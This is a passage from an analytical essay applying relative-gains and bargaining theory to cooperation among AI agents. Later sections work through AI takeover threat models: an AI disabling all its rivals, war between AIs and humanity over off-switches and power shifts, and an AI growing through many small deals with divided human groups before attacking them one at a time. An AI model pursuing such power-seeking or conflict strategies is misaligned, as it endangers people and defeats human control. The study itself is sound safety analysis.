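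The chance that B finds another partner can give A a reason to cooperate even if A adds up its rivals' gains. At $r = 1$, A's payoff is −5 if it accepts the deal. If it refuses and B makes the same deal with C, A's rivals gain 25 units and A's payoff is −25. A should therefore accept if it thinks B has more than a 20% chance of finding a replacement. This seems to be a stronger reason than averaging to expect cooperation among many agents, because it holds even when A fears B as much as it would if B were its only rival. However, C must be willing to make the deal, and A and C might prefer to refuse B if they could both commit to doing so.

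### Grieco's criticism and Snidal's reply

The argument over these assumptions began soon after Snidal's papers appeared. In a joint exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco claimed that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist arguments. Snidal defended his analysis and added a proof meant to show that his central result, that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, doesn't depend on the assumptions Grieco had objected to.

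A proof of this kind can make the result more general, but not unconditional. In the working formula, dilution disappears if A adds up its rivals' gains, and a theorem can't establish whether a particular agent has reason to do that. Grieco's complaint has some force, because realists worry about a partner that becomes dangerous, and assuming that the danger spreads evenly over all rivals excludes that case. But a realist who says that dilution never happens has to explain why B would be as likely to threaten A when it has ten other targets as when it has none.

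In the exchange, Powell discussed how to choose between different assumptions about what states want and about the constraints they face. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. For AI agents, the advantage of Powell's approach is that we can ask what a third agent would do, instead of assuming a weight for B's gain.

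In the earlier fighting example with $m = 10$, B's 65 units against A's 60 gave it a 69% chance of winning. Suppose there is a third agent, C, with 50 units. If C would help defend A, the two have 110 units between them and B's chance of winning falls to about 0.5%, so A can safely let B gain 15. If C would join B's attack, A is almost certain to lose, and C's presence makes the deal more dangerous. If C would stay out of the fight, B's chance is still 69%. An extra rival therefore makes B's gain less dangerous to A only if B would have to fight that rival too.

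More agents can also cause problems unrelated to relative gains. Gallop (2016) argues that the usual finding, that some division is better for everyone than war, results from considering only two parties. In Gallop's three-player bargaining game, war can be an equilibrium, meaning that no player does better by changing its own strategy alone.

A third party can cause such a problem when, for example, three agents must divide 100 units and any two could seize the whole amount from the third, losing 10 units in the process. To keep every pair from attacking, a division must give each pair at least 90 units, which leaves at most 10 for the remaining agent. Since this limit applies to all three agents, their shares can total at most 30 of the 100 units, so no division keeps every pair from attacking. Dilution makes it easier for two agents to create something together while others stand aside,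 but it doesn't solve this problem, in which all three have a claim on the same resources.

### When new agents come from splitting an old one

The analysis so far assumes that each added agent is the same size as the others and leaves them unchanged. Mosher (2003) objects that new states currently come from the breakup of old ones, and that states compare percentage gains rather than the absolute amounts used in the usual analysis. He finds that, under these assumptions, relative-gains concerns can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions even as the number of states rises. His model yields predictions about breakups such as that of the Soviet Union and about mergers such as the European Union.

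Suppose AI systems A and B start with 100 units each. The familiar deal raises A's resources by 10% and B's by 15%, so at $r = 1$ A's payoff is −5 percentage points and A refuses.

Suppose a government orders B's owner to break the system up into ten independent successors with 10 units each. One of them, B1, offers A the same deal, 10 units for A and 15 for itself. A would still grow by 10%, but B1 would grow by 150%. Averaged over A's ten rivals, that is 15%, so A's payoff is −5 again. Splitting B into ten makes the same gain ten times larger as a percentage, which exactly cancels the effect of averaging over ten rivals.

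A would refuse a smaller deal too. If B1 could offer only a tenth as much, 1 unit for A and 1.5 for itself, A's payoff would be −0.5 points.

If A's new rivals had arrived from outside with resources of their own, dilution would have worked:

| A's rivals | A's percentage gain | Average percentage gain of A's rivals | A's payoff at $r = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, with 100 units | 10 | 15 | −5 |
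| B and nine new agents, with 100 units each | 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Ten successors of B, with 10 units each | 10 | 15 | −5 |

In this example, the problem comes from combining Mosher's two assumptions. If all the agents have equal resources, counting in percentages makes no difference, as the second row shows. If A counted units instead, B's breakup would dilute B1's gain to 1.5 and A would accept.

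The breakup does help the successors deal with each other. If B1 gains 10 units from a deal with B2 and B2 gains 15, B1 grows by 100% while its ten rivals grow by 15% on average, so B1 accepts at any weight up to 1. If A were also split into ten, any of the twenty equal agents could make the deal. Breaking up only one of two dominant systems could therefore produce plenty of cooperation among its successors while the remaining large system stays as wary as before.

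Whether an AI agent should think in percentages depends on why it minds its rivals' gains. After the deal, A has 110 units and B1 has 25. B1 has grown by 150%, but it is still far too small to be much of a threat on its own. If B1 makes two more deals on the same terms, it will have 55 units and A will have 130. The percentages matter more if the deals grow with the agents. Three rounds of 150% growth would take B1 from 10 units to 156, while three rounds of 10% growth would take A only from 100 to 133. An agent with an instrumental concern should worry about percentages to the extent that they predict future growth, and a single deal may be weak evidence of that.

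Mosher's point about breakups seems to apply well to AI. An operator can turn one agent into ten by running ten copies, but if it doesn't add computers, each copy has about a tenth of the original's computing power, and the system has more agents but no new resources. A developer that trains a new agent and builds a new data centre for it comes closer to what the simple dilution argument assumes. If the ten copies share goals and would act together against A, A has reason to keep treating them as one rival, whether it counts in units or in percentages.

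## Actions that help or harm every rival at once

Deals in pairs favour Snidal's argument because the bystanders gain nothing, which lowers the average gain of A's rivals. But many things AI agents could do for each other have no bystanders. For example, if one agent publishes a fix for a flaw in software that all of them run, they all benefit.

Suppose writing the fix costs A 2 units, and being safe from the flaw is worth 3 units to every agent, including A. A's own gain is then 1. Each rival gains 3, so the rivals' average gain is also 3, however many of them there are. In the working formula, A's payoff is

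$$U_A = 1 - 3r$$

A publishes the fix only if its relative-gains weight is below 1/3. At $r = 0.5$, publishing gives it a payoff of −0.5, so it refuses however many rivals it has. If A could repair only its own copy and keep the fix secret, it would do that instead.

In paired deals, dilution depended on A averaging its rivals' gains, but here there is no dilution even if A doesn't average them. If all the agents start out equal and A compares itself only with the strongest, it still subtracts $3r$. If A adds up its rivals' gains, its payoff falls as their number grows, from −0.5 with one rival to −14 with ten.

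### The share of rivals that benefit

If an action gives $b$ units to a share $s$ of A's rivals and nothing to the rest, A's payoff is $g_A - r \times s \times b$. In a paired deal, $s$ is $1/N$, which falls as rivals arrive. For a fix that everyone can use, $s$ is always 1. At $r = 0.5$, A's payoff from sharing the fix is:

| Number of rivals | One rival benefits | Half benefit | All benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
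| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

With ten rivals, A would rather share the fix with one of them, which creates 4 units in total, than publish it, which creates 31. A large population of rival agents might therefore trade often in pairs but neglect work that would help them all.

The same reasoning applies to releasing a method openly, such as a cheaper way to train models. A already uses the method, so it might gain only 1 unit from other agents' corrections and improvements, while each rival able to run the method gains 3. If only a fifth of A's rivals have enough computing power to run it, A's payoff at $r = 0.5$ is 0.7, so A releases the method. But those rivals are probably the strongest, and if A compares itself only with the strongest, its payoff is −0.5 again.

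Shared safety research looks more promising when the danger is large. If the research costs A $c$ and is worth $b$ to every agent, A does it when $(1-r)b > c$. At $r = 0.5$ the benefit has to be more than twice the cost, and at $r = 0.9$ more than ten times. Research that costs 2 and saves each agent from losing 100 easily meets this condition, while a modest improvement in reliability may not. But A must be about as exposed to the danger as its rivals. If A would lose only 30 where each rival would lose 100, its payoff from the research at $r = 0.5$ is −22, so it would skip the research and let the disaster happen.

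Restraint can also benefit everyone, as when an agent takes less from a shared resource. If only one agent holds back, its rivals benefit without giving anything up, but an agreement that binds all of them evens out the gains. Suppose each agent can give up 2 to provide 3 to everyone, itself included. With two agents at $r = 0.5$, each gets a payoff of 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. A lone contributor gets −0.5 and its partner 2.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, although at $r = 0$ each agent would contribute regardless of what the other did.

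With eleven agents, each gets 15.5 if all contribute, and an agent that holds back while the other ten contribute gets 16. The gain from holding back is still only 0.5, but each agent loses much more if the agreement collapses. If a single refusal ends all contributions forever, two agents need a discount factor of at least 0.2 to sustain the agreement, and eleven need only about 0.03. More agents help here because each one adds a benefit for all the others, not because of dilution. The calculation also assumes that every agent notices a refusal and responds to it.

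### Taylor's game of difference

The political scientist Michael Taylor studied this kind of problem before Snidal did. *The Possibility of Cooperation* (Taylor, 1987) criticises the argument that people need a state because they won't otherwise provide public goods, which anyone can enjoy without contributing. The effect of group size that Taylor takes most seriously is that conditional cooperation, in which each member contributes only as long as enough others do, gets harder as the group grows.

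Taylor also describes a "game of difference", in which each player maximises a weighted mix of its own payoff and its lead over the other player. With more than two players, he replaces the lead with "eminence", a player's average lead over the others. He takes the word from Thomas Hobbes, whose account of life without government he reads as a game of this kind. Taylor's formula is the same as the working formula with $r = 1 - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on a player's own payoff. He acknowledges that a player might instead count how many others it is ahead of, or add up its leads.

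Taylor shows that a prisoner's dilemma remains a prisoner's dilemma when players also seek eminence, regardless of the number of players. This holds if a defector's payoff rises with each additional cooperator and players put at least some weight on their own payoffs ($r$ below 1).

Under the first condition, a defector always gets more than the cooperators in the same game, so its average lead is never negative and a cooperator's is never positive. Seeking eminence can therefore only add to the existing reason to defect. At $r = 1$ the players still defect but, as in the two-player game, no longer mind the result.

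This theorem starts from a game that is already a prisoner's dilemma in absolute terms. The example of the fix goes a little further, because the concern with relative gains creates the dilemma there. Neither result contradicts Snidal on paired deals, because each player in Taylor's game chooses one action that affects everybody.

The two kinds of case conflict if we read Snidal's conclusion as a general claim about the number of rivals. The project summary on CORDIS bases its objection about public goods on a master's dissertation, which assumed that states care about both relative and absolute gains. The working formula supports the objection. Snidal's conclusion seems reliable only for deals whose benefits stay mostly with the partners.

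The project's author also wanted to study goods that a group can withhold from outsiders, and groups whose members might leave for another group. Withholding a good would let agents choose $s$. At $r = 0.5$, A would be willing to share its fix with up to two-thirds of its rivals, so a club that left out the remaining third could succeed where open publication would fail.

### Harm to one rival and harm to all

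The same arithmetic works in reverse for harm. Suppose an attack costs A 2 units and destroys 10 units belonging to each rival it hits. At $r = 0.5$, A's payoff depends on how many rivals it hits and on whether hitting more of them costs more:

| Number of rivals | Hits one rival | Hits all, total cost 2 | Hits all, cost 2 per rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
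| 3 | −0.3 | 3 | −1 |
| 10 | −1.5 | 3 | −15 |

Attacking one rival out of ten is a poor use of resources, because the other nine also benefit from a weaker competitor without doing anything. More agents therefore make feuds less attractive, as dilution would suggest. But if a single attack can reach every rival with no extra effort, adding rivals doesn't make it less worthwhile. Attacks on widely used software can come close to this.

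Biologists have described a similar pattern in animals. They define spite as behaviour that harms the animal itself but harms another animal more. *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, a letter in *Nature*, discusses Verner's suggestion that animals may come to hold larger territories than would otherwise be best for them, because this keeps others away from limited resources. An AI agent could do much the same by reserving computing time it can't use. If the supply is fixed, this hurts every agent that needs some.

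The extreme case is an attempt to gain a decisive advantage over everyone. Suppose every agent has 50 units and A can spend 10 on an attempt to disable all its rivals. If it succeeds, the rivals lose an average of 50 units each, which is worth 25 to A at $r = 0.5$, however many rivals there are. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 40%. If A could also seize its rivals' resources, each additional rival would increase A's gain from success.

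Having more rivals can still protect them, because A has to disable them all, like a system seeking sole control in the Lag-Attack-Defense model. Suppose A has a 90% chance of disabling each rival, the attacks succeed or fail independently, and any survivor can restore the others. A's chance of complete success is then 90% against one rival but only 35% against ten, and it falls below the 40% threshold once there are nine. If all the rivals depend on the same vulnerable software, however, the attack may work against either all of them or none, in which case A's chance stays at 90% no matter how many there are.

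### A market with rivalrous firms

Competition between firms is a fuller example, because one firm's output affects the price that all the others receive. In a Cournot market, several firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to produce. Suppose the price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make.

With $n$ firms that all have the same weight $r$, the working formula leads to a price of

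$$10 + \frac{90(1-r)}{n+1-r}$$

| Number of firms | Price at $r = 0$ | Price at $r = 0.5$ | Price at $r = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 40 | 28 | 10 |
| 3 | 32.5 | 22.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 14.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 10.4 | 10 |

Firms that care only about relative profit drive the price down to cost even if there are only two. Suppose two ordinary firms produce 30 units each, so the price is 40 and each earns 900. If one raises its output to 35, the price falls to 35, and that firm earns 875 while the other earns 750. An ordinary firm wouldn't do this, because it loses 25. But a firm with $r = 1$ would, because its rival loses more, 150.

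The temptation remains with ten firms. Each ordinary firm then produces about 8.2 units and earns about 67. A firm that produces one more unit loses about 1, but it moves ahead of all nine rivals at once because each of them loses about 8.

The table does show that rivalry affects the price less as firms are added. The gap between the first and last columns is 30 with two firms and about 8 with ten. It shrinks because ordinary competition among ten firms has already removed most of the profit that rivalry would destroy, not because of dilution.

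Low prices hurt the firms but help their customers, so rivalry between sellers may be good for everyone else. Rivalry over a shared resource that gets worse with use doesn't have this benefit. Suppose agents share a computing cluster and, with the same numbers as in the market, each unit of use is worth 100 minus total use and costs 10. The agents would do best by using 45 units in total. Two ordinary agents would use 60, and two that cared only about relative gains would use 90, at which point the cluster is worth no more to them than it costs.

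### Selection and imitation

Firms can end up at a price of 10 even if none of them cares about its rivals, because selection favours firms that do better than the others.

In biology, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if a rare newcomer with a different strategy can't spread through a population that uses it. The standard definition assumes an infinite population, in which one newcomer has no noticeable effect on everyone else. Schaffer (1988) extended the definition to finite populations in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*. He found that players with a stable strategy are "spiteful", meaning they act to lower their competitors' payoffs as well as raise their own.

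This happens because a newcomer in a small population changes the conditions that the others face, so it can spread by hurting them more than it hurts itself. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) cites Schaffer's result that the stable strategies in a two-player game are exactly the symmetric equilibria of a game in which players care only about the difference between their payoffs. Selection then works as if $r$ were 1, whatever the players want.

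Schaffer also found that spite grows stronger as the population gets smaller, whereas the market price stays at 10 for any number of firms. The results differ because the actions reach different numbers of rivals. If agents meet in pairs, a newcomer's opponent is only one of its $N$ rivals, so harming that opponent lowers the rivals' average payoff by $1/N$ of the harm, the same dilution as in paired deals. In the market, a firm that raises its output harms all its rivals at once. Consistent with this, *Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning* (Vallee and Yildizoglu, 2007) reports that the only stable strategy in a finite market of this kind is the one that brings the price down to cost.

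States may face similar pressures. In *Evolutionary determinants of war*, Konrad and Morath (2013) apply Schaffer's definition to small groups of players, such as countries in one region. In their model, evolutionarily stable preferences lead players to fight rather than accept some peaceful divisions of resources that they would accept in an ordinary equilibrium.

The same argument works with imitation in place of survival. *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) models firms that copy the output of whichever firm earned the most in the previous round, apart from occasional random mistakes. In the long run, these firms reach the outcome where price equals cost, which economists call Walrasian.

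If one of the two firms that produce 30 units each raises its output to 35 by mistake, it earns 875 and the other earns 750, so the other copies it. Both now produce 35 and earn 700, down from 900. Further mistakes can push output up in the same way until each firm produces 45 and earns nothing. If one then cuts its output to 40, the price rises to 5, and the firm that cut earns 200 while the other earns 225. Both are better off, but the firm that cut its output now earns less than its rival, so it copies the rival and goes back to 45.

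*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends the result to other games, including some about shared resources and contests for a prize. Schipper also notes that convergence is fairly fast because one suitable mistake is enough to start it.

The outcome depends heavily on whether firms learn from each other (social learning) or only from their own results (individual learning). Vriend (2000), in *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning*, compared the two using a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly selects and varies successful strategies. According to Vallee and Yildizoglu, firms reached the Walrasian outcome with social learning and the ordinary Cournot outcome with individual learning. Other researchers questioned how far this result depended on Vriend's set-up. Vallee and Yildizoglu's own analysis supports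 the contrast, but they find that individual learning reaches the Cournot outcome only under certain conditions.

The theory is also sensitive to its assumptions. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, show that even a slight difference in firms' costs undermines the prediction of a Walrasian outcome, although that outcome still predicted the results of their experiments well. Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025), in *Evolving Rules*, let firms change how they learn as well as how much they produce. Firms tend to adopt the rule with the best average profit over time, and may all settle on choosing the most profitable response to their rivals' last outputs. The ordinary Cournot outcome can then persist, allowing firms to escape the contest that imitation alone would keep going.

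### AI agents selected by ranking

These results matter for AI agents if developers select them by rank. Suppose a developer puts ten trading agents in one market, keeps the one that earns the most, and replaces the others with copies of it. Even if each agent tries only to increase its own profit, this selection favours any agent that hurts the other nine more than it hurts itself. After enough rounds, the agents could behave as if $r$ were 1, even though nobody gave them that goal.

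Two papers on language models provide some related evidence. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) identifies a reward that falls when a peer succeeds as one of three conditions that together lead agents to interfere with that peer. In the competitive debates of *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), increasing the group from four to ten agents did not significantly change competitive behaviour. This result would be expected if each agent competes with all the others at once, but a comparison of two group sizes is weak evidence for that explanation.

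A developer could avoid much of the problem by testing candidates separately. Suppose each candidate faces the same opponent, which always produces 30 units. A candidate that produces 30 earns 900 and one that produces 35 earns 875, so the less aggressive candidate ranks higher. If the two candidates faced each other instead, the one that produced 35 would win by 875 to 750. Separate tests work because a candidate can't lower the scores of the agents it is ranked against.

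The developer could also rank whole groups by their total profit. That would favour groups that cooperate, but in this market it would teach the agents to act as a cartel. Total output would fall to 45 and the price would rise to 55, at the customers' expense.

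## One powerful AI facing humanity

In most of the calculations with many agents, every rival had the same strength. If one AI controls more resources than all the others combined, a small agent has much more reason to worry about that AI than about its other rivals. The number of rivals may also be unclear, because copies of one program could act together and humanity could bargain as one party or as many.

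### Weighting rivals by capability

A simple adjustment is to replace the average in the working formula with a weighted average, in which each rival's weight is its share of all the rivals' capability:

$$U_i = g_i - r \sum_{j \neq i} w_j g_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{c_j}{\sum_{k \neq i} c_k}$$

Here $c_j$ is the capability of rival $j$, measured by the units it holds before the deal. If all rivals are equal, each weight is $1/N$ and the formula is the same as before. The weights also give an effective number of rivals:

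$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{j \neq i} w_j^2}$$

Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is. With ten equal rivals, their squared shares add up to 0.1 and the effective number is 10. If one rival holds nearly everything, the effective number is close to 1, however many weak rivals there are.

Suppose one AI holds 60 units and forty small agents hold 1 each. A small agent then has forty rivals with 99 units between them. The large AI's weight is 60/99, or about 0.61, and each small rival's weight is about 0.01. The squares of the forty weights add up to about 0.37, so the forty rivals count as about 1/0.37, or 2.7.

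At $r = 1$, a small agent will deal with another small agent if it gains more than about 1% of what its partner gains. To deal with the large AI, it must gain more than 61% of what the AI gains, compared with 50% when an agent has two equal rivals. The large AI has forty equal rivals, so it will accept just over 2.5% of what the small agent gains. The two can therefore make a deal, but only if the AI lets the small agent have a substantial share.

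The table shows how these figures change with the AI's share of the 100 units, if the forty small agents split the rest equally:

| Large AI's units | Weight on its gain for a small agent | Small agent's effective number of rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4 (all equal) | 0.03 | 40 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 17.3 |
| 40 | 0.41 | 5.7 |
| 60 | 0.61 | 2.7 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 1.5 |

Setting the weights in proportion to capability is an assumption. An extra unit is probably more dangerous when the rival that gains it already has the means to use it. But an agent with 1 unit may already be defenceless against an AI with 60, in which case a 61st unit changes little. The weights are most plausible when the AI is strong enough to threaten the others but they could still resist it.

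The weights also depend on what counts as a single agent. Suppose the 60 units belong to sixty copies of a program, with 1 unit each. If the copies act independently, a small agent has 99 equal rivals and puts a weight of 0.01 on each copy's gain. If the copies pool their gains, the weight is 0.61. At $r = 1$, the agent should accept a deal that gives a copy twice what the agent gets if the copies act independently, but refuse it if they pool their gains.

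### Goldstein's model of war between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein treats AIs and humanity as two parties. The paper covers AIs whose goals conflict with ours, that can reason strategically, and that are roughly as powerful as humans. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have little reason to bargain. When power is roughly equal, some settlement is normally better for both sides than war, as it is between two AI systems, but Goldstein thinks three causes of war could still apply.

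One cause is an information failure: the sides disagree about who would win. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over. If they agree on the odds, their expected winnings add up to 80%, which leaves 20% to share in a settlement. But if humanity thinks it has a 90% chance of winning and the AIs think they have a 40% chance, humanity will insist on at least 72% and the AIs on at least 32%. These demands add up to 104%, so no division can satisfy both. When war would destroy 20%, bargaining fails whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%.

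Goldstein expects such disagreements both because AI systems are hard to measure and interpret and because nobody has fought a war of this kind before. Uncertainty alone wouldn't cause a war if both sides drew the same conclusions from the evidence, but AIs and humans may analyse it very differently. Many people may also assume that AIs can never be more than obedient tools, and so treat a human victory as certain. In the example, bargaining would then fail if the AIs put their own chances above 25%.

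Power shifts are another cause of conflict. AIs are likely to become more capable, sometimes in sudden jumps, as developers use more data and computing power. AIs may also improve themselves. Humanity might therefore prefer to fight before its position gets worse.

For example, suppose 100 units are at stake in each of two years, and whoever wins a war in the first year takes the units for both. War again destroys 20% of what is at stake. If humanity's chance of winning is 90% this year and 10% next year, fighting now is worth $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 200 = 144$ units to humanity. The AIs could offer humanity all 100 units this year, but next year they would expect 72 units from a war and would leave humanity no more than 28. Humanity would therefore get at most 128 units from peace, which is less than 144, so it would fight now. If humanity's chance fell only to 60%, it could count on at least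 48 units next year, so an offer of more than 96 this year would prevent war.

Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that bargaining can often still prevent war when power shifts gradually. Bargaining is harder when the dispute is about power itself. If AIs accept an off switch, they become weaker, and if humans let AIs improve themselves even a little, the AIs become stronger. A compromise on either issue therefore changes what each side can demand later.

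Goldstein's remaining cause concerns how far a war escalates. Opponents often limit a war by using focal points, which are solutions that each side expects the other to recognise, such as a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt. Each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is the better choice for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

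As in the earlier stag hunt, caring about relative gains makes cooperation harder. If both sides have a relative-gains weight of 0.2, each needs to be about 88% confident that the other will show restraint. Above a weight of 0.25, total war is the better choice whatever the other side does.

Human armies have some reason to spare enemy civilians because their own side has civilians too. AIs may have no civilians or territory to protect, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating similarities between the two sides, for instance by giving AIs their own territory or publishing a list that matches each human city to a cluster of computers. The list would probably deter attacks only if the AIs couldn't easily copy themselves out of the threatened clusters.

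### One AI, a swarm or a union

Goldstein claims that the same analysis applies to one superintelligence, a swarm of identical agents, and a union or government of different AIs. On this view, the structure of the agents matters less than the structure of the game. That seems right for a swarm whose members share goals and pool their resources, since sixty copies with 1 unit of resources each are then equivalent to one AI with 60.

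It's less convincing for a union of AIs, because its members might leave or make separate deals with humans. Some of Goldstein's own proposals depend on this, such as building AIs with many different designs, so that they find it hard to coordinate, and giving each AI a strong attachment to a human state. The paper borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which twenty people face a man with six bullets and can't overpower him unless they coordinate. If such measures could prevent a war, the difference between facing one AI and facing a union matters a great deal.

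Goldstein could reply that the claim covers only AIs that are already organised well enough to fight. But those AIs may later split if humans offer some of them better terms, and a two-party model leaves out that possibility.

Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, gives a further reason for doubt. In the paper's three-player game, which concerns a policy that affects all three, war can be an equilibrium even if the players know each other's strength and would keep any agreement.

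Suppose three equally strong parties disagree about what share of the world's computing power AIs should control. Humanity wants 0%, a cautious group of AIs wants 20%, and an ambitious group wants 100%. The winner of a war sets the share. For humanity, the harm from fighting is as bad as a shift of 5 percentage points away from its preferred share. The equivalent shift is 20 points for the cautious AIs and 32 for the ambitious ones.

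If humanity fights the cautious AIs, the outcome is equally likely to be 0% or 20%. Counting the losses from fighting, this is as bad for humanity as a settlement of 15%, so humanity will reject anything higher. If the ambitious AIs fight humanity, the outcome is equally likely to be 0% or 100%. Counting the losses, this is as good for them as a settlement of 18%, so they will reject anything lower. In both wars, the party left out would lose more by joining than by staying out. No settlement can therefore keep the peace. If the two groups of AIs became a single party with one aim, some peaceful settlement would exist, whatever that aim was.

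This result has limits. Gallop notes that if the three parties are only dividing something among themselves, and each fights for itself, some division is always better for everyone than war. The three-party game also becomes equivalent to a two-party one if allies gain a large enough advantage from fighting together. Goldstein's claim therefore holds better for AIs that are far more effective together than separately.

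According to figures Gallop cites, military disputes between two states have about a 2% chance of becoming wars, compared with about 10% for disputes among three. But more serious disputes may draw in more states, so the number of participants may not explain the whole difference.

### When humanity is divided

Humanity may not act as one party either. Suppose an AI holds 5 units and twenty human groups hold 4.75 each, for a total of 100. The AI makes one deal with each group, and each deal gives the AI and the group 1 unit each. Afterwards the AI has 25 units and each group has 5.75, so the AI's share of the total has risen from 5% to about 18%.

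No group had much reason to refuse. For a group deciding before any other deals take place, the AI's weight is about 0.05, so the deal has a payoff of 0.95 even at $r = 1$. The last group to decide faces an AI with 24 units, but the AI's weight is only 0.18, and the payoff is 0.82.

Comparing percentages, as Mosher recommends, doesn't make the danger more obvious to a group that looks only at its own deal. The first deal increases the AI's resources by 20% and the last by only about 4%, while the group involved gains 21% in both cases. Over all twenty deals, however, the AI's resources grow by 400%.

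The groups may end up worse off by their own standards. If all twenty deals go ahead, a group with $r = 1$ gains 1 unit but subtracts about 0.95 for the other groups' gains and 1.05 for the AI's, using the weights from before the deals. Its payoff is about −1, compared with 0 if nobody had made a deal. Yet each group does better by dealing, whatever the others do, because a group that refuses gives up 1 unit and lowers the AI's final share only from 17.9% to 17.4%.

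A united humanity could instead bargain over all twenty of the AI's deals at once. Together the deals create 40 units, so the AI's share would stay at 5% if it received only 2 of those units. A single group could ask for the same split in its own deal, but it can threaten to refuse only one of the twenty.

The growth in the AI's share matters most if it can later attack the groups one at a time. The table repeats the twenty deals for several rounds and uses the earlier fighting formula with $m = 1$:

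| Rounds of deals | AI's units | Each group's units | AI's share of the total | A group's effective number of rivals | AI's chance of beating one group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 4.75 | 5% | 20 | 51% |
| 1 | 25 | 5.75 | 18% | 14.4 | 81% |
| 2 | 45 | 6.75 | 25% | 10.4 | 87% |
| 5 | 105 | 9.75 | 35% | 6.6 | 92% |

As long as every deal splits the gains equally, the AI's share can approach 50% but never exceed it, so the AI remains weaker than humanity as a whole. But after one round it would have an 81% chance of beating a single group, compared with 18% against all twenty together.

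Dilution makes it easier for each group to cooperate with the AI, but it can also weaken resistance to the AI's rise, because no single deal seems dangerous enough to refuse.

Goldstein recommends more trade between AIs and humans, because it gives both sides more to lose from war. That benefit also depends on whether the human groups respond together. Suppose a lead is more decisive, with $m = 2$. After the first round, the AI could then expect to gain about 4.2 units by attacking one group, before subtracting its losses from fighting. If the other nineteen groups keep trading with it, the AI loses only 1 unit of trade per round. If they all stop, it loses 20 units per round, and the attack is not worthwhile.

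### Whether several superintelligences are safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who proposed the Lag-Attack-Defense model, tentatively conclude that humans would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, or having values that match humanity's. If a single AI defeats all the others, the winner has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a large population survives, about 10% of its members will be aligned and can speak up for human interests. Even if most of the AIs are not aligned, humans might also have influence as part of a coalition, as small states sometimes do.

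The argument depends on how many aligned AIs humans need. If each AI's alignment is independent of the others', the chances are:

| Number of equally powerful AIs | At least one is aligned | At least 5% are aligned | At least 20% are aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 65% | 26% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 98% | 0.2% |

If each AI independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, then in a large population close to 10% will almost certainly be aligned. That's good for humans if 5% would be enough to protect them, but if they need 20%, a hundred AIs are much worse than one. The AIs' alignment may not be independent, though. If developers all use the same flawed training method, their systems could all be misaligned. In the extreme case where either all or none are aligned, the chance of a good outcome is 10% for any number of AIs.

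*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on whether one AI or many will control the future, gives a different reason to prefer several. If no AI can take over, developers can learn from the failures of the first and do better with the second and third, but if a single AI dominates, they get no second attempt. The essay points out that alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without having seen it or its predecessors, and that it took several years of trial and error to develop methods that worked reasonably well. This argument seems stronger than the 10% example because it gives a reason to expect the share of aligned AIs to rise.

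The essay also compares misaligned AIs to criminals, whom a mostly cooperative society can contain. But containment requires that a high proportion of AIs are aligned and that attack isn't much easier than defence. The comparison is therefore not very reassuring if 90% of the AIs are misaligned.

Competition could also reduce aligned AIs' share of resources over time. An AI that spends part of its resources on helping people may grow more slowly than one that spends everything on expansion. Suppose aligned AIs start with 10% of all resources and grow by 90% a year, while the others grow by 100%. The aligned AIs' share falls to about 6% after ten years and 0.8% after fifty. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* suggests that AIs' values might also drift as they learn from each other, and that most random changes would move those values further from human ones.

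Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge the danger that humans could become bystander casualties in a long war between AIs. They concede that if such wars are common enough, a one-time gamble on a single AI might be safer. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* notes that measures that prevent a misaligned AI from taking over could also prevent an aligned one from stopping its misaligned rivals.

Even AIs that do exactly what their owners want could be dangerous in large numbers. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues for having many AIs but lists the unchecked spread of dangerous technology among the risks. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concludes that humanity could survive if there were only a handful of superintelligences, controlled by a few governments. Suppose, for illustration, that each owner has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe that nobody else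 can stop. The yearly risk is then about 5% with five owners and 63% with a hundred. By this measure alone, one owner would be safest, so the case for a handful depends on whether the chance to correct mistakes is worth the extra risk.

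## Many agents that combine into two blocs

When twenty human groups bargained separately, each put a weight of about 0.05 on the AI's gain. If they bargained as one, the AI would be their only rival and the weight would be 1. Dilution therefore depends less on the number of agents than on the number of sides. Agents are on the same side, or in the same bloc, if they pool their gains or act together against others. If a hundred agents form two blocs, the blocs can be almost as wary of each other as two single agents would be.

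### How pooling undoes dilution

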